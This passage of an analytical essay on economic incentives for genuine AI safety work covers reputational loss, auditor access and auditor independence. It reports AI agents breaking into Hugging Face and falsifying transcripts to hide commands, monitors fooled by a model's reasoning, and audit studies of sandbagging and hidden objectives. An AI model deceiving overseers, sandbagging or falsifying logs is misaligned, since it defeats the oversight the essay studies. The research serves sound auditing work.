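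Outside verification can't directly fix this last kind of ignorance. That takes research, though incident reports can give researchers more cases to study and repeatable evaluations can expose bad tests. In the meantime, heavier penalties could do harm, because a company that faces a large loss over a flawed measure will work on raising its score rather than on safety.

### Effort is easier to see than success

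People who work at these companies might reply that insiders can at least tell a real effort from a cosmetic one. They don't need a theory of alignment to know whether a safety team received the computing time it was promised, whether managers moved a threshold just before a launch, or whether anyone reads the alerts. An outsider could also easily check some of these facts. Before July, an engineer at OpenAI could presumably have listed which workloads the chain-of-thought monitor covered, and an auditor who asked for the list would have seen that some were missing.

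An auditor can catch the crudest cosmetic work, because they can see directly that a company has skipped a precaution. But they learn much less from seeing that a precaution is in place, because a monitor can be on and still catch very little. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new, with their efficacy and limits "poorly understood". When Anthropic tried out new monitors on its own incidents, one type would have satisfied an inspector with a checklist but missed the case the company found most worrying, because the monitor accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that the situation was a simulation.

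Companies can also be wrong about whether their precautions work as intended. In an April 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing a model called Mythos Preview. It did not think the errors posed significant risks for that model, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

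Effort is good evidence that a company is sincere about safety, but not that its safety work succeeds. Anthropic put considerable effort into its pre-release audits and still missed the behaviour that led to its worst incident. If outsiders reward visible effort, companies have a reason to install monitors but less reason to find out whether they work. To test a monitor, an auditor should plant examples of misconduct among ordinary records and count how many it finds.

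## What being found out costs a company

If an auditor publishes evidence that a company's monitor misses most misconduct, customers may leave, staff may resign, and officials may stop taking the company's word. The exposure loss, L, is what these reactions would cost the company. In the base case, L was $1 billion, half the loss at which real safety work would break even.

Nobody has measured L for an AI company. The closest evidence comes from other industries, where economists have estimated how much value companies lost when the public learned of their misconduct.

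### Putting a price on reputation

Most of these estimates come from event studies, which measure how far a share price moved because of a piece of news. Researchers first use past prices, often about a year of them, to work out how the share usually moves with the market. They then compare the usual pattern with what happened when the news came out:

**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

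Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is how strongly it responds to the market. Take a company worth $10 billion, with an α of zero and a β of 1. On the day its misconduct becomes public, the market falls 1 percent and the company's shares fall 4 percent. The abnormal return is −3 percent, so the news cost shareholders about $300 million.

Some of that $300 million is the fines and damages that investors expect the company to pay. If they expect $50 million, the other $250 million is the reputational loss, which is the profit they think the company will lose because customers buy less, or because lenders and suppliers ask for better terms. Investors could be wrong, and the $250 million also includes any cost that the researchers fail to account for.

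When a company has misreported its accounts, estimating the cost of lost trust requires a further subtraction. If the company exaggerated its assets, its share price was too high. The price would fall once investors had the right figures, even if they trusted the managers as much as before.

### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined all 585 cases from 1978 to 2002 in which US federal authorities acted against a company for misreporting its finances. In the cases with enough data, it attributed about 25 percent of the lost share value to the correction of false figures, 9 percent to expected legal penalties and 67 percent to lost reputation. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and about three more when the misreporting was exposed.

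A few huge cases greatly raise these averages. The mean loss was $397 million, but the median was about $21 million. Reputational losses were larger at companies that depended more on implicit contracts, which are unwritten promises, such as a supplier's promise to maintain its quality.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters, by contrast, lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties. Among cases with known penalties, according to a summary of the research by the asset manager Mirova, fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26 percent of a company's market value, while share value fell by an average of 0.62 percent. When the researchers left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, about a fifth of the fall looked reputational, but they couldn't distinguish that fifth from zero.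 Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the result and found no significant reputational penalty in more recent data either.

The usual explanation is that customers and investors can change the terms on which they deal with a company once they learn it cheated them, while people who live downstream from its factory generally can't, because they never dealt with it.

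Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, tested this explanation in Britain. The news there was unusually easy to date because, until about 2011, financial regulators usually said nothing until they had finished a case and set the fine. American investigations produce announcements over several years, so researchers have to add up the reactions. Armour and his co-authors began with 341 announcements and kept 40, after discarding those that concerned individuals or unlisted companies, had leaked early, or coincided with other news.

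| Misconduct | Cases | Average abnormal change in share value | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported accounts, US | 384 | −38%, over all announcements | About two-thirds of the fall |
| Environmental violations, US | 478 | −1.69%, on first report of an allegation | Not distinguishable from zero |
| Financial misconduct that harmed customers or investors, UK | 26 | −2.62% | About 2.3 points of the fall |
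| Financial misconduct that harmed third parties, UK | 14 | +0.24%, not distinguishable from zero | None detected |

The 38 percent figure covers a whole series of announcements and the 1.69 percent figure only the first, so they are not directly comparable. The comparison with legal penalties is more informative. In the British cases, fines for harming third parties were on average slightly larger, relative to the company's value, than fines for harming customers or investors, so lighter fines cannot explain why the shares held up. But there were only 14 cases. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the listed-company cases they had discarded, the average fall for harm to customers or investors shrank to 1.32 percent and was less certain.

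If AI follows the same pattern, L depends on whom the exposed weakness threatens. A business can cancel its contract if a coding agent deletes its files. But a customer who uses a model to summarise documents may see no reason to leave even if the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. For dangers like this, fines and damages may have to make up most of L. In a column on the economics site VoxEU, Armour, Mayer and Polo likewise argued that penalties in finance should be much greater when the victims are third parties.

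AI may be different. A business that plans to run OpenAI's agents inside its own network could learn something about its own risk from the break-in at Hugging Face, because agents that attack a stranger's systems might also misbehave in a customer's. A depositor, by contrast, learns little about the safety of their savings from a bank's lax checks on money laundering. So some harm to outsiders could reduce trust in an AI company more than the pollution studies suggest. This argument is stronger for accidents that reveal a general fault in a model than for deliberate misuse, where the model may have done exactly what its user asked.

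### When a good reputation helps

A company's existing reputation can also affect how much it loses when it is found out. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, found that activities aimed at society at large, but not those aimed at trading partners, gave companies some reputational insurance. AI companies use the word "safety" for both published research on catastrophic risks and promises of reliable service, but by analogy the research might protect them better.

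In *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, Minor and Morgan (2011) studied 184 product recalls by large US companies between 1991 and 2006. They used a rating agency's scores to sort the companies by whether they did conspicuous good, such as investing in local communities, and whether they did harm, such as unethical marketing.

| Company's record | Recalls | Average abnormal change in share value | Standard deviation |
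|---|---|---|---|
| Does good, avoids harm | 19 | +1.10% | 2.97% |
| Does neither good nor harm | 55 | −0.50% | 4.63% |
| Does harm only | 83 | −0.90% | 5.86% |
| Does both good and harm | 27 | −2.51% | 8.97% |

Minor and Morgan concluded that good works protect a company with a clean record, but that people see them as an attempt to hide a bad one. They also argued that a bad manager can easily copy and advertise good works, whereas avoiding harm takes constant and mostly invisible effort.

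The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion implies. The companies in the bottom row lost 1.6 points more than those that only did harm, but there were so few recalls, and returns varied so widely, that the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points, and chance could easily have produced it. Minor and Morgan also caution that their ratings are coarse and that a fall in share price includes the direct cost of a recall as well as any damage to reputation.

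Even if the pattern is real, a company gets a bad mark only after outsiders notice some harm. Until then, a company doing cosmetic safety work looks as if it belongs in the top row.

Rhee and Haunschild (2006), in *The Liability of Good Reputation*, found the opposite effect in US car recalls from 1975 to 1999. Carmakers with better reputations suffered a larger market penalty when they recalled cars. People expect more from a maker known for quality, so a defect disappoints them more.

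The two results can both be true. Reputational insurance seems most plausible when a company is known for general decency and nobody can tell whether an accident came from bad luck or bad management. A reputation is more likely to make matters worse if it rests on the quality that failed. A company like Anthropic, whose brand depends on safety, would be in that position after a serious safety failure. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *Does Social Responsibility Help Protect a Company's Reputation?* reports that people who already thought highly of an organisation's customer care were less swayed by bad news about that care.

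The same article found that social responsibility did more to protect companies whose customers had little expertise. Expert customers gave more weight to a reputation for quality. A company's charitable image may therefore reassure people who use a chatbot at home more than it reassures an engineering firm that can run its own tests.

Any protection may not last. HEC Paris, citing research by Shiu and Yang, says that the insurance effect quickly disappears after a further bad event. Minor and Morgan's case study of the medical device maker Boston Scientific is consistent with this. Adjusted for market movements, the company's shares rose 5.5 percent after it recalled a stent in 1998, but fell 5.7 percent after a second recall in 1999 and 18.9 percent after one in 2004. The later recalls may simply have been more serious, so the case doesn't establish that the insurance effect disappeared.

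In the base case, suppose a good reputation reduces the loss from a public flag by a quarter, to $750 million. A company that does cosmetic work has a 12 percent chance of a public flag, so it saves $30 million on average. A company that does real work has an 8 percent chance and saves $20 million. Because the cosmetic company saves $10 million more, the left side of the inequality falls from $40 million to $30 million. If a good reputation instead increases the loss by half, to $1.5 billion, the left side rises to $60 million, which is still not enough to make real work pay.

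A company can also try to repair its reputation after exposure, possibly with more cosmetic work. Cai, Raghunandan and colleagues, in *Reputation-Building Actions After Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, classified 21,932 press releases that companies issued before and after major violations such as oil spills. Companies took more reputation-building actions after the violations, but these typically did not benefit the people affected. Many were aimed at consumers, whatever the violation, and the stock market responded positively. Later penalties for the same kind of violation fell less at companies that took more of these actions. An AI company's later incidents are therefore a better guide than its safety announcements to whether it has learned from an earlier one.

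### After the incidents of 2026

No study isolates what exposure cost any AI company in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares that summer, so researchers had no daily share price to examine. Google's parent company was publicly traded, but changes in its share price also reflect advertising, cloud computing and much else.

Usage and revenue are poor measures of an incident's effect on a company. A company might gain users after an incident because it released a better model, but it might have gained more without the incident. Contracts can also keep business customers for months after they have lost confidence. Resignations are hard to interpret because employees often know about a problem before the public does. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic, for instance, may have had nothing to do with what outsiders had learned. Polls usually measure attitudes to AI in general,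 and someone alarmed by AI may still use it at work.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of how little a victim may demand. Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). He asked instead for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). Handing over all the computing power would have cost OpenAI a tenth of the base-case L.

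Much of the debate soon moved away from OpenAI's conduct. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how many AI companies signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They feared that officials would restrict these models in response to the break-in, although the models responsible were OpenAI's own closed models. OpenAI later signed the letter too.

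By September, distrust extended to the whole industry. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that critics distrusted the leading companies' motives for seeking regulation, and also distrusted some of the safety organisations close to them. General distrust can make L smaller for the company at fault, because customers who distrust all developers equally have less reason to switch. If an incident damages every developer's reputation, careful developers bear part of the loss even though they did nothing to cause it.

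Researchers have looked at AI incidents elsewhere, with limited results. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21 percent at five US financial companies. Five companies are too few for a general estimate, and one or two that were already in trouble could account for a loss that large. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 incidents, but it compares them with what companies told investors and leaves any link to share prices for future research.

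### Would a stock-market listing raise the loss?

Olson wrote in September that observers expected Anthropic to seek a valuation of $2 trillion when it went public. If exposure cost a company of that size 2.3 percent of its value, as in the British cases that involved customers or investors, L would be $46 billion. With the other base-case values unchanged, real safety work would then pay even if it cost $1.8 billion more than cosmetic work.

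That calculation is probably too optimistic. The average company in the British sample was worth about £24 billion, and Armour and colleagues found that larger companies lost proportionally less reputation. They also studied misconduct that a regulator had established, whereas an auditor's warning about a model might concern harm that has not happened and may never happen. If the danger fell mainly on third parties, the reputational loss could be close to zero, whatever the company was worth.

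The $46 billion would also come from the company's size, which it would have with or without a listing. Private investors lose money too when customers leave. But once shares are listed and trade daily, employees and managers who hold them can see within hours how much a bad audit has cost them, and they may take more interest in preventing the next one.

A listing also makes many more people investors, which could matter more. A company's trading partners may not react when it misleads the public about a danger to strangers. But if it makes the same false claim in a document for investors, it has deceived people who can sell their shares, charge more for new capital or sue. The accounting cases suggest that deceiving investors is very expensive. Listing could therefore raise L for false statements about safety even when the danger is only to outsiders.

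A company that writes little about a public danger in its filings gives investors little reason to feel deceived if its safety work is exposed as cosmetic. *Whose Risks Count?* found that companies' filings covered failures of AI systems far more often than harms to society, and that disclosure seemed to catch up with incidents only where someone could hold the company to account.

Shareholders could also make real safety work more expensive. Olson reports that global markets dipped on the Monday after four leading US AI companies endorsed a possible pause in development, as investors considered what a slowdown would do to economies worldwide. A one-day dip in response to an industry-wide proposal is weak evidence of how investors would treat a single company that delayed a model. But if they sold its shares because of the delay, managers would count the fall in share price as part of K,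 so a stock market listing could raise both sides of the inequality.

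## What auditors can find with deeper access

Deeper access to a company's models, files and staff should help auditors distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, which would increase the test separation in the inequality. It can also let auditors examine the safety work itself as well as the resulting system.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four main kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only give the model inputs and study its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and lets auditors train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers what the company has beyond the model itself, including training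 data, code, internal test results and technical staff.

### One company's claims at each level

Suppose a company claims that it has removed a model's ability to help make biological weapons and that its safety team must approve every release.

An auditor with black-box access can test a model by asking for dangerous help in many different ways. A company could pass this test with cosmetic work, by training the model to refuse the questions it expects auditors to ask. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. This matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

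With grey-box access, an auditor can see how close the model came to answering and use that to search for wordings that get it to answer. This makes shallow refusals easier to break. But the company could still pass if its training had hidden the ability so well that no question would reveal it.

An auditor with white-box access can test whether a company has removed a harmful ability by training the model on a few harmful examples. If the ability returns that easily, the company has only hidden it. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which such training almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

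White-box access can also give auditors evidence that a model lacks a fault, which they can rarely get just by questioning it. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might pander to its users' politics. If a classifier can't tell from the model's internal activity whether a user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to treat the two differently, though such tools are still imperfect.

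Even so, a company could show the auditor its best-protected model while its own engineers use a version without the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this kind of mistake "portfolio blindness". A model's weights also don't show whether the safety team approved its release. For that, the auditor needs the dated approvals, the messages people sent when they raised concerns, and private conversations with staff who know whether a manager overruled those concerns.

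Even with deeper access, auditors would miss some cosmetic work. For example, a safety team may have approved a release after a test that no model could have failed, and the paperwork would still be in order.

### What company records add

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, which combine access to the model with access to the company. Its cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
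|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; mostly black-box, with a few internal documents | Gaps between the documents and what staff do | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; grey-box, with internal records and interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; white-box, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
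| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, auditors largely take the company's word for how it works. At the second, they repeat some of the company's tests, read its release checklists and ask staff how the company makes decisions in practice. They could then report that the company followed its approval process for a particular release. Two companies with nearly identical safety frameworks could therefore get very different reports.

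None of these costs is large compared with the $80 million difference between real and cosmetic work in the base case, though they don't include the risk of a leak. When *Frontier AI Auditing* appeared in January 2026, only the first level was achievable immediately. An audit can go out of date within days if the company relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool, so the higher levels include continuous monitoring.

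Companies have since given auditors more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. A METR team has also worked inside Anthropic since October, with some of the access that employees have. People in the field call assessors who work this way embedded evaluators.

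Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedded evaluators. Apollo, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out that outsiders have usually tested the finished model shortly before its release. Such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to an alert.

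"Embedded" can describe very different arrangements. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged the terms to fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give little weight to the evaluators' findings.

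### Does deeper access find more?

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had planted in a model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. The comparison can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

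A larger experiment gave a less encouraging result for white-box tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs.

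The best tool raised the success rate to 58 percent without using the target model's internals. A helper model wrote many varied pieces of text, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse, and one designed to push the models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3 percent.

These results show that a company can grant white-box access without making an auditor any more likely to find the fault. They don't prove that such access is useless. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it often failed to use good evidence from a tool. Expert humans might do better. The agent also had no access to training data, unlike the successful team in the 2025 game.

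More access can also produce more false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could catch models that sandbag, meaning they hide their abilities during tests. One team trained some models to sandbag and gave harmless models odd habits to confuse the auditors. The auditors misjudged most of the models, even after inspecting their internals and training them further, and many of their errors were false alarms.

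Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. An auditor therefore couldn't treat improvement as proof that a model had been hiding ability, though a developer could still use the technique to measure what a model can do.

### Three tasks with different needs

Goyal and colleagues studied whether more data or computing power can make up for an auditor's limited access to a model. Small neural networks, called probes, stood in for the auditor. The researchers varied how much of the model each probe had access to, starting with the model's output and working back through its hidden layers, the internal stages between input and output. They also varied the number of queries or transcripts each probe received and the probe's size, which represented computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

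For a fairness audit, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. For a manipulation audit, it had to detect when a developer substituted a plausible-looking response that the model had given to a different input. For a lie-detection audit, it classified a language model's reply as a lie or not.

The table gives the fairness results as reductions in the average error, for a gap that can range from 0 to 1. The other results are changes in a score, which is the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

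| Task | More access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (1,650 small classifiers) | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Manipulation (1,500 small classifiers) | Score rises from 0.50 to about 0.7 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies (4 large language models) | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 with the most data |

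Detecting manipulation depended on deeper access. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however much data or computing power it had, because a swapped answer looks like a genuine one from outside. The hidden layers keep traces of the input the model actually received. In the fairness audit, the outputs contained all the information the probe needed, and the main need was for more outputs.

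For lies, most of the benefit of seeing hidden layers came from the first one the probe could access, which was the closest to the output. With that layer and 100 transcripts, a probe scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 it reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With that layer and 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98.

These scores came from the kind of lie the probes were trained on, where someone had instructed the model to deceive. Even with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on those lies to 0.67 on other kinds, so an auditor who tested the probe only on familiar lies would have thought it almost perfect. For a check that gives only a yes or no, this score equals (1 + t − f)/2, so 0.67 corresponds to a test separation of 0.34, which is lower than the 0.4 in the base case.

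The manipulation and fairness tasks used tiny classifiers, trained for the purpose, that each took five numbers as input. These tasks show clearly why outputs alone can't expose a careful swap, but they are a poor guide to how much of a frontier model an auditor needs to see. The lie-detection task used language models with up to 72 billion parameters, though its transcripts came from a benchmark rather than ordinary use.

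### Six days at OpenAI

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is a good test of what access achieves in practice. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI set the study period, 26 June to 13 July.

The three investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data.

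The auditors were originally due to spend two days on site. At first they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this selection left gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set, found with a simple search for agents that used the message board.

The investigators could then check for themselves how complete the records were. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their files accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. An auditor who can run a test like this depends much less on what the company chooses to hand over.

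The extra days also let the investigators correct a simpler mistake. Until their third visit, they thought a label in the messages referred to a phase of some project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work.

They also found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record so that they appeared to run one command while running another. No one could have discovered this by questioning a finished model. The cases they found were small and obvious trials, but auditors can no longer assume that a log is accurate just because nobody at the company has altered it.

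Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), so the investigators could not read most of the material. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote more than a thousand pages. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. But they could not have done the work in the time they had without AI help.

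The agreed questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its own investigation was sound or whether its planned repairs would help. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They learned a lot about the agents but very little about whether OpenAI's safety work was real. To judge that, they would have needed to know who saw the warnings in May and June, what those people decided and why.

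### Secrets, security and privacy

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Rivals could copy their training methods, a thief could misuse stolen weights, and transcripts may contain users' private conversations. Even black-box access carries some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research that extracted training data from models through queries alone. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company shows evaluators material that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, and the evaluators publish their conclusions.

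Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can have deep access without taking anything away. A company can run the auditor's tests on its own servers and return only the results. Auditors can develop a test on a mock model, then submit it to run on the real one. They can also work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and laws can punish leaks, as they do for financial auditors. Casper and colleagues suspect that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another.

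Remote access is the least settled of these options. An auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal numbers, so the company and the auditor need a way to resolve disputes over particular requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that the company should not be able to watch the auditor's tests, since it could then train its models to pass them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that when data is too private to share, an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditor. That would protect users, but the auditor would face the same problem as the investigators at OpenAI, who often could not check what their AI agents told them.

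Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company unwilling to open its model's internals could bargain with the auditor, offering more data or computing power instead. This trade might be reasonable in a fairness audit, but it would be worthless in the manipulation audit, because the probe learned nothing from yes-or-no answers, no matter how many it was given. A company with something to hide would presumably offer whatever helped the auditor least.

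Auditors need to know in advance how much each resource would help with the task. Researchers can only work that out on models they can fully inspect and whose faults they already know, which for now are mostly small or openly available. Auditors also need records of who approved a release, because they can't get that information by querying the model.

### What better access is worth

Suppose deeper access lets auditors flag 80 percent of unsafe systems, up from 60, and only 10 percent of safe ones, down from 20. The test separation rises from 0.4 to 0.7. With the other base-case values unchanged, the left side of the inequality becomes

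**0.25 × 0.4 × 0.7 × $1,000 million = $70 million**

This is much better than the original $40 million, but real work still costs $80 million more than cosmetic work. The assumed improvement is also optimistic, given how badly the lie detectors did on unfamiliar lies.

The change would slightly lower the expected loss from public flags for a company that does real work, from $80 million to $77.5 million, because the drop in false alarms would outweigh the greater chance of catching a system that had turned out unsafe. It would raise the expected loss for a company that does cosmetic work from $120 million to $147.5 million.

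At this higher test separation, real safety work would become profitable once the chance of an effective public check passed about 29 percent, instead of 50 percent. But auditors who see more secrets may be able to publish less of what they find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

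Access to records and staff could be more valuable than access to the model, because the inequality no longer includes the quality gain when an auditor can judge the work directly. Suppose auditors flag 80 percent of companies that skipped the precautions they had promised and 10 percent of those that took them, a difference of 0.7. The left side of the inequality is then 0.25 × 0.7 × $1,000 million, or $175 million, which is more than twice the extra cost of real work.

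That figure assumes that the promised precautions are real safety work. If auditors check only whether companies keep their promises, companies have a reason to make promises that are easy to keep. For example, holding a review meeting before every release takes little effort and produces thorough records showing that the promise was kept.

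## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor

Deep access helps auditors find faults, but AI companies usually choose their own auditors and have some say in what the public reads. A company that uses this influence to keep bad findings private can make cosmetic work more profitable than it would be with a weaker auditor.

The test separation was 0.7 for the auditor with deeper access. With the other base-case values unchanged, the left side of the inequality is $280 million times v, where v is the chance that a check takes place and its result becomes public.

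| Auditor | v | Expected loss, cosmetic work ($ million) | Expected loss, real work ($ million) | Left side ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.25 | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| Deep access | 0.25 | 147.5 | 77.5 | 70 |
| Deep access, company redacts bad findings | 0.1 | 59 | 31 | 28 |
| Deep access, free publication | 0.5 | 295 | 155 | 140 |

Real work costs $80 million more than cosmetic work, so it pays only if the auditor can publish freely. If the report can be redacted, a company doing cosmetic work expects to lose about half as much as it would under the base case's weaker auditor.

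The company also benefits from the auditor's good name. Customers hear that respected researchers have worked inside the company, and few customers will read the contract. In the base case, cosmetic work was more profitable than silence only if a reputation for safety was worth more than $140 million. With a good auditor and heavy redaction, that threshold falls to $79 million, and the auditor's name probably makes the company's reputation worth more.

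If everyone knew that companies removed only bad findings, readers could treat every gap in a report as bad news. But companies also have legitimate secrets to remove. If reports on safe and unsafe systems have the same number of gaps, readers can't use the number of gaps to judge which systems are safe.

### An experiment with factory auditors

The best evidence on auditors hired by the companies they audit comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 the state's High Court required plants that might pollute heavily to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. At the plants later studied in an experiment, a private firm measured pollution three times a year and reported to the plant and the state's pollution control board. The rules looked strict on paper, since a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row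 and could lose its licence for false reports.

Auditors, plants and the board all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average. People in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

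Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to change the system for a random half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned each one an auditor at random and paid every auditor 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within two weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched these backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors.

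Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that particles from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit at 93 percent of these plants, and only just within it at 73 percent, but the colleges found 59 percent of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

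The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that did not pay them. This is good evidence that the incentives, rather than better auditors, caused the improvement.

The study's estimates allow a rough calculation of the effect on the inequality. Under the old system, about 44 percent of readings were over the limit and auditors reported about 16 percent as over it, so they revealed at most 35 percent of violations. Under the new system, about 38 percent were over the limit and auditors reported about 33 percent, so they revealed at most 86 percent of violations. If AI auditors with deep access reported only 35 percent of what they would otherwise flag, the left side of the inequality would fall from $70 million to about $25 million. At 86 percent, it would be about $60 million.

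About six months after the last audits, a separate survey also found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was small enough that it could be due to chance. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

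Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, for which the board reserved its harshest penalties. In the year before the study, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. The average improvement also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

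The researchers tested all the changes as one package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay mattered, but all auditors in the new system got it at the same time. The researchers doubted that the parts would work well alone. Without backchecks, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, even an auditor who expected backchecks would want a reputation for leniency.

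### What an AI audit can copy

AI companies could pay into a common pool, and somebody else could set the fee and choose the auditor. But the Gujarat scheme worked because the colleges could remeasure the pollution. They sampled the same places as the auditor, using the same methods, and the researchers could treat the results as the truth.

No one can measure the safety of an AI system in this way. Two capable evaluators may study the same model and disagree in good faith, as the AI safety researchers who scored research proposals often did. The model may also recognise that it is being tested by one evaluator but not by the other. If the pool paid auditors for agreeing with a second team, they would have a reason to report whatever they expected that team to find.

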